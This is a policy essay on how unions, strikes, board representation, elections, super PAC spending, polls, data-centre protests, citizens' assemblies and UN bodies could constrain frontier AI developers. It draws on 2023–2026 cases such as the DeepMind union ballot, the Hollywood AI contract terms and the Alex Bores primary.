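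A vote among union members is a poor predictor of how other workers will vote. At Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, British staff rejected union recognition in November by 75.3 per cent to 24.7 per cent, on a turnout of 93.2 per cent. Recognition would have given them a right to be consulted about AI and layoffs, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). But Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier, which may have frightened some of the other staff.

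Even if the union wins the ballot, it might not be able to bargain over military contracts. British law gives a recognised union the right to negotiate pay, hours and holidays, and DeepMind argues that staff can't bargain over which contracts the company accepts. A personal right to refuse a project is closer to an ordinary working condition, so it may be easier to win than an end to military sales.

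DeepMind's staff could try to force wider talks with a "research strike", in which they would stop improving products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. Customers could keep using Gemini, so the strike would not stop sales within days, as a strike at a car factory does. Google would still lose ground to competitors, which could become expensive within months because the leading model changes so often. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years. But Google has AI staff in other countries who could take over some of the work.

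The clearest gain so far came from Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had supported the union and resigned because she thought DeepMind's military contracts lacked adequate human oversight. She then publicised an employment contract that banned researchers from disparaging DeepMind for the rest of their lives. According to Steinhorn, the company is now considering amending these employment contracts. That would make it easier for outsiders to learn what happens inside the lab, whatever the result of the ballot.

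The union Prospect has a separate agreement with Google that lets it meet about 7,000 other British employees in the company's offices, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google said it signed the agreement to comply with new employment law. This access helps Prospect recruit members, but the agreement doesn't require Google to negotiate with them.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

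The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", from staff at frontier developers, asked the American government rather than any company to help slow AI development. Unlike the Google petitioners, its signatories therefore did not have to ask their employers to fall behind rivals.

The letter may have encouraged the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse a slower pace in September, but the attack on Hugging Face had also given them a strong reason to do so. The signatories had less success with the government they were addressing, since Trump threatened developers that slowed down.

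### What Hollywood and the docks negotiated

Unions in other industries have won binding terms on AI. American screenwriters got theirs in 2023 after a 148-day strike. Under their contract, a studio can't make a writer use AI, and it has to tell a writer if material it hands over came from AI. The studio may still generate a script, but the script doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* overstates these terms, describing the contract as making studios disclose AI use to the public and stopping them from generating original content in place of writers.

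That definition protects writers' pay. A studio normally pays less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, so it could have saved money by generating a bad first draft with AI and hiring a person to fix it. Under the contract, the person who fixes it gets the pay and credit of a first writer. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts, and the union reserved the right to object.

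Film and television actors struck for 118 days in 2023, mainly over pay and digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face, body or voice. A studio now needs the actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If it makes the replica with the actor's participation, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked. For a wholly synthetic performer that resembles no particular person, the studio only has to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment.

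Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a six-year contract the following February. The contract bans port equipment that operates with no human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment once they and the union agree on staffing, and employers reportedly promised a union job for each new semi-automated crane.

The dockworkers' terms last until September 2030. The Hollywood contracts of 2023 ran only until mid-2026, so the unions had to defend their AI terms again less than three years after winning them, and by then the studios had better AI.

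### What automation does to a strike

Suppose a company earns $10 million a day and a strike used to stop all its output. If software can now do 60 per cent of the work, the same strike stops only 40 per cent. The company's loss is

L = (1 − a) × V × T

where a is the share of output that software can produce, V is the value of a day's output and T is the length of the strike in days.

| Share software can produce | Loss from a 30-day strike | Days needed to cost $300 million |
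|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 30 |
| 60 per cent | $120 million | 75 |
| 90 per cent | $30 million | 300 |

Before automation, the company would do better to accept demands costing $200 million than to sit through a 30-day strike, but with 60 per cent automated, the strike would cost it less than the demands. The workers could strike for longer, but few families can go without wages for 75 days, let alone 300.

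The calculation assumes that software can keep doing its share of the work when the rest stops. If human crane operators still have to move every container, a port that has automated 90 per cent of its tasks might shut down completely when they walk out. Automation could give a small group like this more leverage, even as other workers lose theirs.

Most workers would still do better to bargain early for terms that protect their position later. Video game performers did this in 2025, when they won the right to suspend consent for new material from their digital replicas during a strike. Without that right, a company could replace a striking actor with the actor's own replica.

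But workers may not see the need to organise in time. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali describes a software engineer who was proud of becoming an "AI manager" who no longer had to write code. Natali fears that AI will eliminate jobs before the people in them start to think of themselves as workers with common interests. He would rather give displaced workers a share in the machines that replaced them, a share they would keep after strikes stopped being a threat.

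### Why American law makes this difficult

Union membership peaked in the 1940s at about 35 per cent of American workers, according to Futurism's *AI Could Cause Workers to Rise Up Against the Corporations*. Andrias puts it today at 6 per cent in the private sector and 1.3 per cent in professional and technical services. Nearly 70 per cent of Americans approve of unions, so hostility to them can't explain much of the decline. Andrias attributes much of it to the law, because employers can delay recognition for months or years and the penalties for illegally firing organisers are tiny.

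Federal law only requires employers to bargain with their workers' union over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". A union can raise other subjects, but it can't hold up a contract until it gets its way on them. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, though it did have to bargain over the effects on its staff.

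How far this limits bargaining over AI depends on what the AI does. An employer would probably have to discuss a system that disciplined staff or set their hours, but it could refuse to discuss selling a model to the Pentagon. If AI replaces a whole department, the employer may argue that it only has to negotiate the effects, and the union might then get severance pay and some retraining. Common Dreams' *Bargaining to Save Our Jobs from Artificial Intelligence* compares this to apportioning damages after a car crash instead of preventing it, and argues that workers should have the right to bargain over how an employer introduces AI in the first place.

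American unions also mostly have to bargain with one employer at a time. Andrias notes that this suits AI badly because developers spread the work across engineers, contractors, data labellers and cloud suppliers at different companies.

### Data workers

In 2023, contract workers for YouTube Music in Texas voted 41 to 0 for a union. Google refused to negotiate and argued that the workers' employer was the outsourcing company Cognizant. American labour officials disagreed, but the contract with Cognizant ended in February 2024 and the workers lost their jobs.

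Data workers in poorer countries are in an even weaker position. In 2021 OpenAI hired the outsourcing company Sama to label violent and sexual text, so it could train software to filter such material out of ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya took home between about $1.30 and $2 an hour. If they had stopped work, OpenAI could have hired labellers in another country. The doctors and programmers who now check specialised answers would be harder to replace, so they have more bargaining power.

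Kenyan content moderators have turned to the courts as well as unions. After the contractor Sama dismissed them in 2023, more than 180 moderators sued both Sama and Meta, whose platforms they had moderated. Meta objected that it was not their employer and had no base in Kenya, but in 2024 an appeal court let the case go ahead. If courts hold companies responsible for working conditions at their contractors, companies have less to gain from using contractors to avoid that responsibility.

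Moderators from several countries have formed the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators, which the Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* (2026) cites as an example of workers responding to exploitation in the technology industry. An international alliance could make it harder for companies to avoid one country's union by moving the work elsewhere, but only if it has members in most of the places where the work could go.

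### Do unions hold back useful technology?

A union answers to its members, who may want to keep jobs that machines could do better or more cheaply. Customers then pay more, and people who might have found work in a more productive company lose out. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian found some support for this worry in *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017). They compared American companies where a union narrowly won an election with others where it narrowly lost. Three years later, the companies with a new union were producing 8.7 per cent fewer patents. The result of a close vote is partly luck, so the union is a likely cause of the difference.

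But patents measure what a company invents, and most employers will buy their AI from someone else. The dockworkers' ban on full automation is a more direct example of a union blocking technology. The ban may have reduced productivity less than critics assume, because a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. However, the dockworkers did not know how well later technology would perform, and their ban applies regardless.

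Unions can also agree to automation in return for compensation. In 1960 dockworkers on the American west coast let employers introduce new machinery in return for $29 million over five and a half years, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. Productivity rose sharply. The deal gave much less to casual workers and to young people who would otherwise have found jobs on the docks. A machinist writing for American Compass recalls telling a colleague who feared automation that "machines that make more can pay more". Workers benefit in this way only if they keep their jobs or have made a deal like the one in 1960.

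Delay may also be useful when a technology is dangerous or doesn't work well. Nurses who refuse an unreliable diagnostic tool protect patients as well as themselves. But a union has no particular reason to object to a tool that is safe for its members and risky for everyone else, so union bargaining can't replace safety rules.

### Workers on company boards

Workers who sit on the board can influence a decision before a company makes it. Investors might then invest less, fearing that workers would claim the returns. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested this in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021) with data from Germany, where a supervisory board appoints and oversees a company's managers.

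Until August 1994, German stock corporations had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform then exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but left the rule in place for older ones. The researchers compared companies founded shortly before and shortly after the reform. To check whether founding dates mattered for some other reason, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

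Companies with worker directors ended up with more capital, in total and per employee. They also outsourced less work and employed somewhat more skilled staff. The researchers found no clear effect on profitability. Workers did not get a larger share of the company's gains, and capital's share of income rose.

The results are reassuring for investors but disappointing for anyone who hopes that board seats will spread the profits from AI. A third of the seats may be too few to change how a company divides its income. On a board of seven like Anthropic's, workers would have two directors, whom the other five could outvote. Those two would still see the same papers as the rest of the board, so managers would find it harder to hide a military contract or a failed safety test from staff. The study covers ordinary German companies, many of them small, and can't show whether employees of a frontier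 developer would vote for caution. Many of those employees own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down.

### Giving workers formal standing

New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that workers need an established place where the main decisions about AI are made, and that worker and community organisations need money and organisers to make use of it. Without money for expert help, a union representative who has to question a technical proposal will depend on what the company says about it.

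A right to consultation would be the smallest change. Commonplace's *Breaking AI’s Black Box* proposes requiring American companies with at least 500 employees to explain a new AI system and discuss it with staff before using it. The rule would cover more than half of the American workforce, including people without a union. Employers would have to respond to workers' concerns in writing but would still make the final decision.

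Sectoral bargaining would give workers more power, because a single agreement could cover every employer in an industry. No company could then undercut the others by ignoring the terms on AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* examines this approach and industry boards that set minimum standards. Either could include contract workers the current system leaves out, but employers would resist, and Congress would probably have to change the law.

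Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes in *Solidarity Insurance for AI* that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. People who lost their jobs to AI could no longer strike, but they would have a reason to stay in contact with a union. A union of unemployed members would have little leverage over employers, but it could still organise them as voters. Some unions are already taking their case to Congress with help from AI safety groups. The Economic Policy Institute published a statement calling for federal protections for workers, signed by Encode AI, the Future of Life Institute and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

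## Can the public restrain the companies through elections or citizens' panels?

Workers who can no longer strike can still vote, but elections restrain AI companies only if governments side with voters over the companies when the two disagree. Political scientists disagree about how often governments do this.

### Whose preferences become policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page collected 1,779 questions from surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002 on whether Americans favoured a particular change in national policy. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, and compared the influence of people on middle incomes, people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and powerful interest groups.

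Support among middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on its own, but its effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page also accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups. The government made a change about 45 per cent of the time when four in five affluent people supported it, and about 18 per cent of the time when only one in five did. Business groups had nearly twice as much influence as groups with a mass membership, such as unions.

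Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups took the same side on about 90 per cent of the policy questions studied. On the 185 questions where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time, or about 98 wins to 87, a gap that chance could easily produce.

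Gilens and Page argued that people have no power of their own if they get what they want only because richer people want it too. This matters most for proposals on which the groups disagree, such as taxes on capital. But their study provides little evidence about economic elites in the sense used here, because an American at the 90th income percentile is more likely to be a senior engineer than a major investor.

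Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) better explains when business loses. He studied rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, because few voters cared and politicians relied on managers' expertise. They had less success on executive pay, which made voters angry. Business influence therefore falls as an issue's salience (how much attention voters pay to it) rises.

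Popular products can weaken this effect. Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen argued in 2020 that companies such as Uber and Amazon can turn attention to their advantage, because customers defend a service they use every day. AI companies also have many users, so more attention might not always hurt them.

### The 2025 Senate vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote that contained a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Hardly anyone outside the industry had noticed the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

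Over the next few weeks, state attorneys general, Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians campaigned against the ban. Some senators tried to save it by tying it to broadband funding and then by shortening it to five years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

The episode fits Culpepper's theory well, although the margin of the vote overstates the strength of opposition to the ban. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. Governors and attorneys general were also defending their own powers, and senators may have listened to them more than to ordinary voters. The White House later pursued much the same aim by executive order, which did not require a vote.

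### Two networks and their money

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot donate to candidates.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million and several other Anthropic employees gave six-figure sums, according to Transformer's *Public First*. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to Public First's parent nonprofit. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic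 ruled out spending its money on elections. This restriction has limited effect, because the nonprofit can use Anthropic's money for its other work and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

Published totals for both networks vary widely because they count different things.

| Network | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money raised in the second half of 2025, by its own account, including nonprofits |
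| Leading the Future | $50.3 million | Money its lead committee reported receiving in almost the same period |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Total spending in press reports |
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | Reported spending for or against federal candidates |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Total spending, by its own account |
| Public First | $26.4 million | Reported spending for or against federal candidates |

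The first figure comes from NOTUS and the second from the committee's filing with the FEC, the agency that records federal campaign money. NDTV Profit reports the $54 million and the $63 million. The $37.3 million is the total in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which agrees with separate reports of $27.38 million in the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and about $10 million in the general election. The last figure, for Public First, is the sum of $18.49 million for its Democratic arm, from Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, and $7.88 million for its Republican arm, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*. Citation Needed reports a lower total of $23.3 million.

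Transfers between committees cause some of the confusion. If one committee gives $10 million to another, which spends it on advertising, their payments total $20 million but buy only $10 million of advertisements. By 14 October, Leading the Future's lead committee had paid out $52.2 million, of which $47 million went to other committees, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. The candidate totals also exclude spending on state elections, staff and advertisements about issues. These items could account for the remaining $37 million that Public First says it spent, but its nonprofit does not have to publish enough detail for anyone to check.

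The candidate totals are therefore the best basis for comparison. They show Leading the Future outspending its rival by about 40 per cent, a much smaller lead than its early fundraising claims implied.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks' largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. According to Fortune (2026), pro-safety groups spent $19 million supporting him, about $15 million of which came from Public First. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who received 39 per cent of the vote.

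Leading the Future could show other legislators that writing an AI law might lose them a seat in Congress. But Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so the result is poor evidence that industry money decided the race. Voters didn't choose an opponent of regulation either, since Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In his victory speech, he said he would not take his cues from either company.

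The campaign also drew more public attention to AI, which on Culpepper's theory should have hurt the industry. Bores told Sledge that the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI". Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and another donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again. In an article reposted by Encode, Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress dismissed the safety advocates' account as spin after an embarrassing loss. The advocates did lose the seat, but the donors' retreat is hard to explain if the race was a clear success for the donors.

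### Why 41 out of 48 is not better than 10 out of 17

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. These success rates, 85 and 59 per cent, depend heavily on which races each network entered.

The table gives invented results that add up to the real totals.

| | Safe seats won | Competitive seats won | All seats won |
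|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 39 of 40 (98 per cent) | 2 of 8 (25 per cent) | 41 of 48 (85 per cent) |
| Network B | 6 of 6 (100 per cent) | 4 of 11 (36 per cent) | 10 of 17 (59 per cent) |

Network B does better in both kinds of seat but has the lower total because it enters fewer races that its candidates were bound to win. Leading the Future did choose mostly safe seats for the general election. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races by late October.

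Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which shows how large this effect can be. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and that about half its money backed losing candidates.

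A national swing to the Democrats makes the comparison even harder. They gained at least 45 House seats and nine Senate seats, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates*. Only 3 to 4 per cent of the money that the two main Republican congressional groups spent on the general election backed winners, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for their Democratic counterparts, according to PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?*. About 65 per cent of Leading the Future's spending in support of candidates went to Republicans, while 70 per cent of Public First's candidate spending came from its Democratic arm. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, which suggests that a candidate's party mattered more than who paid for the advertisements.

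In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Supporters of regulation can reasonably say that the money did not save her, but they can't show that AI was the reason she lost, because Republicans also lost Senate seats in several other states that night.

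### What did the winners promise?

A donor may care less about who wins than about what the winner does. Leading the Future's advertisements gave voters little help in judging what the winner would do. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for fighting Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Neither included any information about the sponsor's plans for AI.

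Some candidates backed by the network have still supported AI rules. McAdams won and called for federal guardrails. Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, supported state AI rules after the network had spent over $2 million on him. On the other side, Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote major state AI laws, to Congress. NDTV Profit reported that Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted after the election that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money.

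That fear makes it harder for Congress to weaken AI rules by law, but may not be enough to pass a law that strengthens them. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and the president can veto them. An industry that wants no new law needs only a minority of senators to block most bills, and its lobbyists keep working between elections.

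The Democratic Party has tried to discourage this kind of spending. Its 2028 presidential candidates will have to denounce certain advertisements by outside groups to take part in official debates, according to Libnanews. The party can't stop those groups from advertising, and the rule doesn't cover campaigns about an issue rather than a candidate.

### What do people say they want?

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated, but the wording of the questions affects what their answers mean. The table includes two national polls cited by Austin and two exit poll results.

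| 2026 poll | Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" | 86 per cent in support |
| Wall Street Journal | Immediate federal regulation | 57 per cent in favour |
| Wall Street Journal | A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place | 63 per cent in favour |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI will do society more harm or more good | Two-thirds said more harm |
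| Exit poll | How much AI and data centres affected their vote | 56 per cent said "crucial" or "a major factor" |

The Quinnipiac question is better than most because it includes a drawback, slower development, although people who dislike AI may not see that as much of a drawback. In the other national poll, more people supported a pause than immediate regulation, which is odd because a pause is more drastic. The pause proposal included a reason and also covered data centres, and either could have raised support.

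The last result, from Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, is strong evidence that voters had noticed AI but weaker evidence that it changed their votes, because people often say a subject mattered when a pollster names it. The economy and Trump's performance are more likely explanations for the size of the Democratic victory.

Extinction, the danger that worries many AI safety researchers most, does little to move the public. In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. The researchers put the harms on a scale where the most mobilising one scored 100:

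- Environmental harm scored 100.
- Job losses scored 58.
- Harm to relationships scored 38.
- Human extinction scored 14.

A score of 14 means that extinction was much less likely to prompt action than damage to the environment. It doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people would act, or that the others think extinction is impossible. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so their answers reflected some real willingness to act.

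Campaigners can talk about the risk of extinction from AI without distracting people from its other harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about this risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate problems. But a politician who responds to public anger will address electricity bills first.

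### The revolt against data centres

Data centres give that anger a local target. Residents object to higher electricity prices, water use, noise and the loss of farmland, and they can say so at a planning meeting. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them. Opponents stalled an estimated $156 billion of planned construction in 2025.

In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas drew on unease about data centres when they defeated Republican incumbents.

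The security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the protests against data centres miss the larger problem, the power of the companies behind them. A town that refuses a data centre protects its own water and electricity, but the company can build in another town and train the same model there. Neither town gains a say in how the company uses the model.

Their argument is right about a single refusal but less convincing when hundreds of places refuse. Frontier developers need enormous amounts of electricity, so widespread opposition could delay their plans and raise their costs. Planning votes are also one of the few ways ordinary people can stop an AI company from doing something. They could use that power to seek more than lower bills, for example by requiring a developer to publish its safety tests before it gets a permit. But few councils have the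 expertise to judge such tests, and a state government could override the requirement.

The protests also show the limits of public attention. Hardly any of the voters who can follow a dispute about a building on the edge of town will follow one about which incidents a developer must report within 15 days, so companies can still expect to have the most influence over rules of that kind.

### Asking a small group instead

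A citizens' assembly tries to solve this problem by giving a few people the time that most voters lack. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group reflects the population. The members hear evidence, question experts, deliberate and make recommendations. AI companies have borrowed parts of this method, and some governments and charities have used it to discuss AI.

| Process | Participants | Selection | Effect on a decision |
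|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Online sample matched to the population on age, sex, income and region | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI's grants for democratic inputs, 2023 | Ten teams with $100,000 each | OpenAI chose from nearly 1,000 applications | Prototypes that OpenAI did not have to use |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Samples meant to reflect each country | Published opinions, with no commitment to follow them |
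| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people | By lot | Recommendations that nobody had to answer |
| Belgium's citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people | By lot | A report that ministers did not have to adopt |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 people a round, from dozens of countries | Online recruitment | Published data, not tied to a decision |

A larger random sample tends to represent the public more accurately. If half the population holds an opinion, a random sample of 1,000 will usually be within about 3 percentage points of that figure, while a sample of 60 may be off by 13 points and a sample of 11 by about 30. A small panel is therefore better suited to finding arguments than to measuring opinion. Some people who are randomly selected also decline to take part, so organisers often adjust the final group by age, education and other characteristics.

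Anthropic ran the most direct test of whether public views could shape a model. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked the public to write principles for Constitutional AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements through an online system called Polis and cast 38,252 votes on them. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar opinions and looks for statements that every group accepts. Leaving out a small statistical correction, it gives each statement a score of

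G = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the share of one group that agrees. Suppose one opinion group has 80 members and another has 20. If 90 per cent of the large group and 10 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has the support of 74 per cent of all participants but scores only 0.09. A statement that 65 per cent of each group accepts scores about 0.42. The method therefore favours common ground over a large majority's preferences. It protects minorities, but it can also push aside the contentious questions on which the public most needs to decide.

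About half the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The researchers trained one model on each set and found that the public version showed less social bias and was about as good at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not release the public version as a product, but when it trained Claude 3 in 2024, it added a principle from the exercise on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

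OpenAI's grants paid for experiments in how to consult people, and the company then set up a team to build on them. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It made some changes to the document and explained why it had rejected others. That is more than most consultations achieve, but OpenAI chose the questions and kept the final decision.

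### Ireland, France and the duty to respond

Assemblies have had much more effect when a government committed beforehand to respond. In 2012 Ireland set up a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair to consider changes to the constitution. The government promised to reply to each recommendation in parliament within four months and to say when it would hold a referendum on any it accepted. The convention recommended same-sex marriage, and 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee examined its report, and in 2018 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

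The Irish government often replied late, and it rejected or ignored many other recommendations. Voters also had the final say, and in 2015 they rejected another of the convention's proposals, to lower the minimum age for the presidency. The duty to respond made the government state a public position that campaigners and journalists could hold it to, but it didn't transfer power to the assembly.

In 2019 French President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 citizens, chosen by lot, to propose fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to enact them as regulations. He immediately rejected three of their 149 proposals, and the 2021 climate law weakened or left out many others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

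The two countries also gave their assemblies different kinds of tasks. Voters can answer yes or no to a question about marriage, while 149 climate measures affect many ministries, budgets and industries. AI policy looks more like the French case. An assembly on AI would probably do better if asked one clear question, such as whether outside inspectors should be able to stop a model's release, than if asked for a whole programme.

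### Does consultation lend legitimacy without giving power?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described a ladder of participation with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle, among forms of tokenism, because people can speak when consulted but can't make anyone listen. Critics of AI companies similarly say that consultation lets a company claim public support for decisions it would have made anyway.

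The company exercises fit this description in one important respect. Participants discussed how a chatbot should answer questions, but they had no vote on whether to train a more powerful model, how quickly to release it, whether to sell it to an army or who should own the company. OpenAI negotiated its 2025 restructuring with two attorneys general and its investors, not with a citizens' panel.

But the exercises did change some things, such as the principle on disability rights and parts of OpenAI's Model Spec. They also developed methods that a government could use. Critics who accuse the companies of using the consultations to gain legitimacy assume that the public knows about them, but most people have probably never heard of them.

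Experimental evidence suggests that an institution can lose public support by holding a citizens' panel and then ignoring its recommendations. In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2023), Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave 3,102 people in Belgium different accounts of how a government had made a decision. Compared with a decision politicians made without a panel, adopting all of a panel's recommendations raised support for the political system, and adopting none lowered it. The case was hypothetical and involved a government, so people might react differently to a company, but the result gives organisers a reason not to hold a panel they intend to ignore.

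A panel would be stronger if the company did not choose its questions. In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has set the subjects for citizens' assemblies since 2019, and the regional parliament has to explain any recommendation it rejects. A law could apply the same idea to AI by giving a panel a public budget, the right to request documents from developers, and the right to a written reply from the regulator within a few months. The panel would then be fairly well informed and independent, but it would still need the regulator to impose consequences.

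### Who speaks for everyone else?

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. They can't vote in the elections that affect most frontier developers, and most of the consultations also exclude them. A thousand people recruited online from dozens of countries can bring new views into a discussion, but they have no mandate from their fellow citizens and are more likely than them to have a good internet connection.

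Governments are the obvious representatives of the public, although many don't answer to voters either. They have also often been absent from international efforts to govern AI. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body examined seven international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the developing world, had taken part in none.

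In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to correct this. One is a scientific panel of 40 people who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from the same country. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. The resolution scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. A country like Kenya, where contractors have labelled data for American developers, can speak there on the same formal terms as the United States.

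Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can compel a company or a government to act. The panel summarises evidence without recommending policies to governments, and its remit excludes military uses. The Dialogue ends in a summary by its chairs rather than a treaty. The United States, the government with the most authority over frontier developers, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, showing little interest in being bound by the process.

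Other countries have more influence when they act together as customers. The EU can refuse access to its market, and smaller countries could adopt common conditions for buying AI for their schools and hospitals. The UN meetings could help them agree on those conditions, and the scientific panel could give them evidence that does not come from the companies. The 2025 resolution does not require governments that host frontier developers to respond publicly to the panel's findings, but other countries could ask for such a duty, similar to Ireland's.
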